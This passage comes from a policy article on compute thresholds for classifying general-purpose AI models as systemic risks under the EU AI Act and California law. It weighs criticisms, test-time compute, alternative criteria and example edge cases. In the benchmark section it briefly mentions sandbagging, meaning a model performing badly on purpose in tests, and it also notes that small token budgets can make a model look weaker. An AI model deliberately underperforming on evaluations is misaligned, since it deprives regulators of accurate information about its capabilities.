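| Keep pace with the largest runs | Compute grows fivefold | 1.3 × 10^27 |

The thresholds for the two goals now differ by a factor of more than 1,000, and 10^25 suits neither goal. With a sixfold efficiency gain, the threshold for a fixed capability would be below the one that identifies general-purpose models, so nearly every general-purpose model would count as a systemic risk.

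One reason to raise a compute threshold is that an ability may become less dangerous once people have defences against it. For example, if a model can find a certain kind of software flaw, companies can use similar models to find and repair such flaws before attackers exploit them. This argument is weaker for abilities such as weapons design, where defences may take years to build. Erben and colleagues suggest raising the threshold if evaluations of the models above it repeatedly find little risk.

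Limited staff are another reason for a compute threshold. A unit that can examine 20 models properly gains little from a rule that sends it 200. But this reason concerns the regulator's capacity rather than the models, and hiring more evaluators would solve the same problem without exempting anyone.

The Act gives grounds for both lowering and raising the threshold. Article 51 mentions algorithmic improvements, which suggest a lower threshold, and more efficient hardware, which suggests a higher one because it lets more developers afford large training runs. But the Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, and the Commission reads this as a standard that moves as those models advance. On that reading, the threshold should generally rise, and designation should cover dangerous models below it.

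Erben and colleagues prefer this approach and would lower the threshold only as a last resort. They assume that training compute is growing faster than efficiency. This is true if efficiency triples each year, but several newer estimates put the yearly gain at sixfold or higher. If efficiency grows faster than compute, a rising threshold could miss models close to the frontier.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

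Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, published the best-known criticism in 2024. According to Erben and colleagues, she argued that smaller models often outperform larger ones, that neither the 10^25 nor the 10^26 threshold has a clear scientific basis, and that the rules don't explain how to count compute in modern designs. She also objected that training compute doesn't account for data quality or better methods, and that a fixed threshold soon becomes obsolete.

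Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds in the same year, in the paper on their features and functions that also recommended counting only pre-training compute. They accepted that compute is a crude measure of risk, but argued that no other measure is as easy to calculate before training, as hard to manipulate and as easy to check. They therefore considered it suitable for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but opposed using it to decide which safeguards a model needs.

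Much of the dispute concerns what a threshold is for. Hooker's examples of small, capable models are strong evidence against treating every model below a threshold as safe, but weaker evidence against using the threshold as a first filter to decide which models need closer scrutiny.

Heim also co-wrote the JRC study, which replies to Hooker's objections one by one. It answers the objection about small models by citing the Commission's power to designate them. This is a fair reply for the EU, but SB 53 gives California no equivalent power. The study agrees that governments should explain their numbers better, and proposes justifying a threshold by the number of models it covers. That would make the choice clearer, but a regulator would still have to explain why the threshold should cover 20 models rather than 40.

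The reply on data quality is less convincing. Erben and colleagues say officials can adjust the threshold when better data or methods reduce the compute a capability requires, but elsewhere they advise against lowering it for this reason because that would bring in too many old models. So in practice, designation would again have to cover capable models that fall below the threshold.

Hooker's objection that fixed thresholds become obsolete has held up well. The study proposes continuous assessment in response, but the power to update a threshold is of little use if nobody uses it, and the EU's figure, which dates from 2023, still seems to be in place three years later.

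### Test-time compute and the threshold

The debate in 2025 and 2026 has turned to test-time compute, which is the compute a model uses when it answers a query. If Toby Ord is right that it can make up for a smaller training run, a developer could keep training compute below the legal threshold and let customers pay for the extra capability when they use the model.

Erben and colleagues exclude this compute from the threshold because customers usually decide how much to use, and the rule applies to developers. This division is workable, since a developer can't know before release how long its customers will run a model. But two models with the same legal classification may differ widely in what a well-funded user can do with them.

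Adding customers' compute to the training total wouldn't solve the problem, because the sum could exceed the threshold without the model becoming more capable. For example, a model might take 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and its customers might together use another 10^25 in a month to answer ordinary questions. The relevant quantity is how much compute someone can usefully spend on one difficult task.

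The Commission can take some of this into account when a provider contests its classification. In its guidelines, it asks for information about the tools a model will use and how much text the model can handle at once, both of which affect how long it can work. The guidelines don't specify a token budget for benchmark results, so a provider could make a model look weaker by testing it with a small budget.

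### Other criteria

Benchmark scores, which the JRC's capability score combines, are the most direct alternative to compute thresholds. With either measure, a developer could make a model do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and officials would have to wait until the model was finished to test it.

Annex XIII also considers the number of users, presuming that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This threshold suits risks that grow with use, such as errors that spread through many companies' products, but it is a poor guide to the risk of biological weapons, where one user may be enough. Providers also know the number of users only after release.

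Training cost is closely related to compute, because most of it pays for the operations that a compute threshold counts. A threshold in euros may be easier for the public to understand, but regulators would have to decide whether to include salaries and failed experiments. The compute it allows would also grow as prices fall. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that the same money buys 1.35 times as much compute each year, so a threshold initially equal to 10^25 FLOP would equal 2.5 × 10^25 after three years. They want the threshold to rise, but this increase is much slower than the growth of the largest training runs.

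| Criterion | When officials can know it | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Simple and hard to fake | Misses better methods |
| Benchmark scores | After training | Measure ability directly | Depend on the test and can be manipulated |
| Number of users | After release | Shows how far harm could spread | Misses rare but severe misuse |
| Training cost | Roughly, before training | Easy to understand | Unclear what to include, and prices change |
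| Developer's revenue | Before training | Spares small companies | Unrelated to the model |

Compute, cost and revenue are the only measures available before a model exists, so combining compute with other measures seems more useful than replacing it. The EU already allows this, because benchmark results can cancel a classification based on compute. The American state laws rely on fixed tests of compute and revenue.

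### Which models does a 10^25 line catch?

Four kinds of model show where the EU's line works and where it doesn't:

| Case | Example | Training compute | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old large model | Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Distilled model | Invented student of a 10^26 teacher | 5 × 10^24 | No |
| Specialised biological model | RoseTTAFold | At most 3.7 × 10^20 | No |
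| Heavily post-trained model | Invented, a quarter added to pre-training | Depends on pre-training | Only if pre-training took more than 8 × 10^24 |

Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, even though newer models are more capable. Meta could argue that the model is no longer among the most advanced. It also has until August 2027 to comply, because it released the model before August 2025. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would exclude the model, and Meta would not need to make that argument.

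The distilled model is below the threshold because the teacher's training compute doesn't count, even if the student is nearly as capable. This may be different when the same company makes both models. The guidelines cite distillation as one reason it is hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, and they treat whatever a provider develops from a large pre-training run as the same model. They don't make clear whether this includes a student with its own pre-training. If it doesn't, the Commission would have to designate the student separately.

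These rules don't cover specialised biological models, whatever their size, because the systemic-risk class contains only general-purpose models. A system that could only design proteins would stay outside the class even if it were trained with 10^26 FLOP, and the Commission couldn't designate it. Lowering the threshold wouldn't bring such tools in, so a government that wanted to cover them would need a separate rule, as the 2023 American order had.

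Whether anyone must notify the Commission about a post-trained model can depend on which company does the post-training. Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds a quarter as much in reinforcement learning. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, and the company must notify the Commission. If a second company does the reinforcement learning independently, it has used less than a third of the original compute, so it normally doesn't become a provider. The first company's own total stays below the threshold, so neither company would have to notify the Commission, although the finished model could be identical. Erben and colleagues would close this gap by adding the two companies' compute together.
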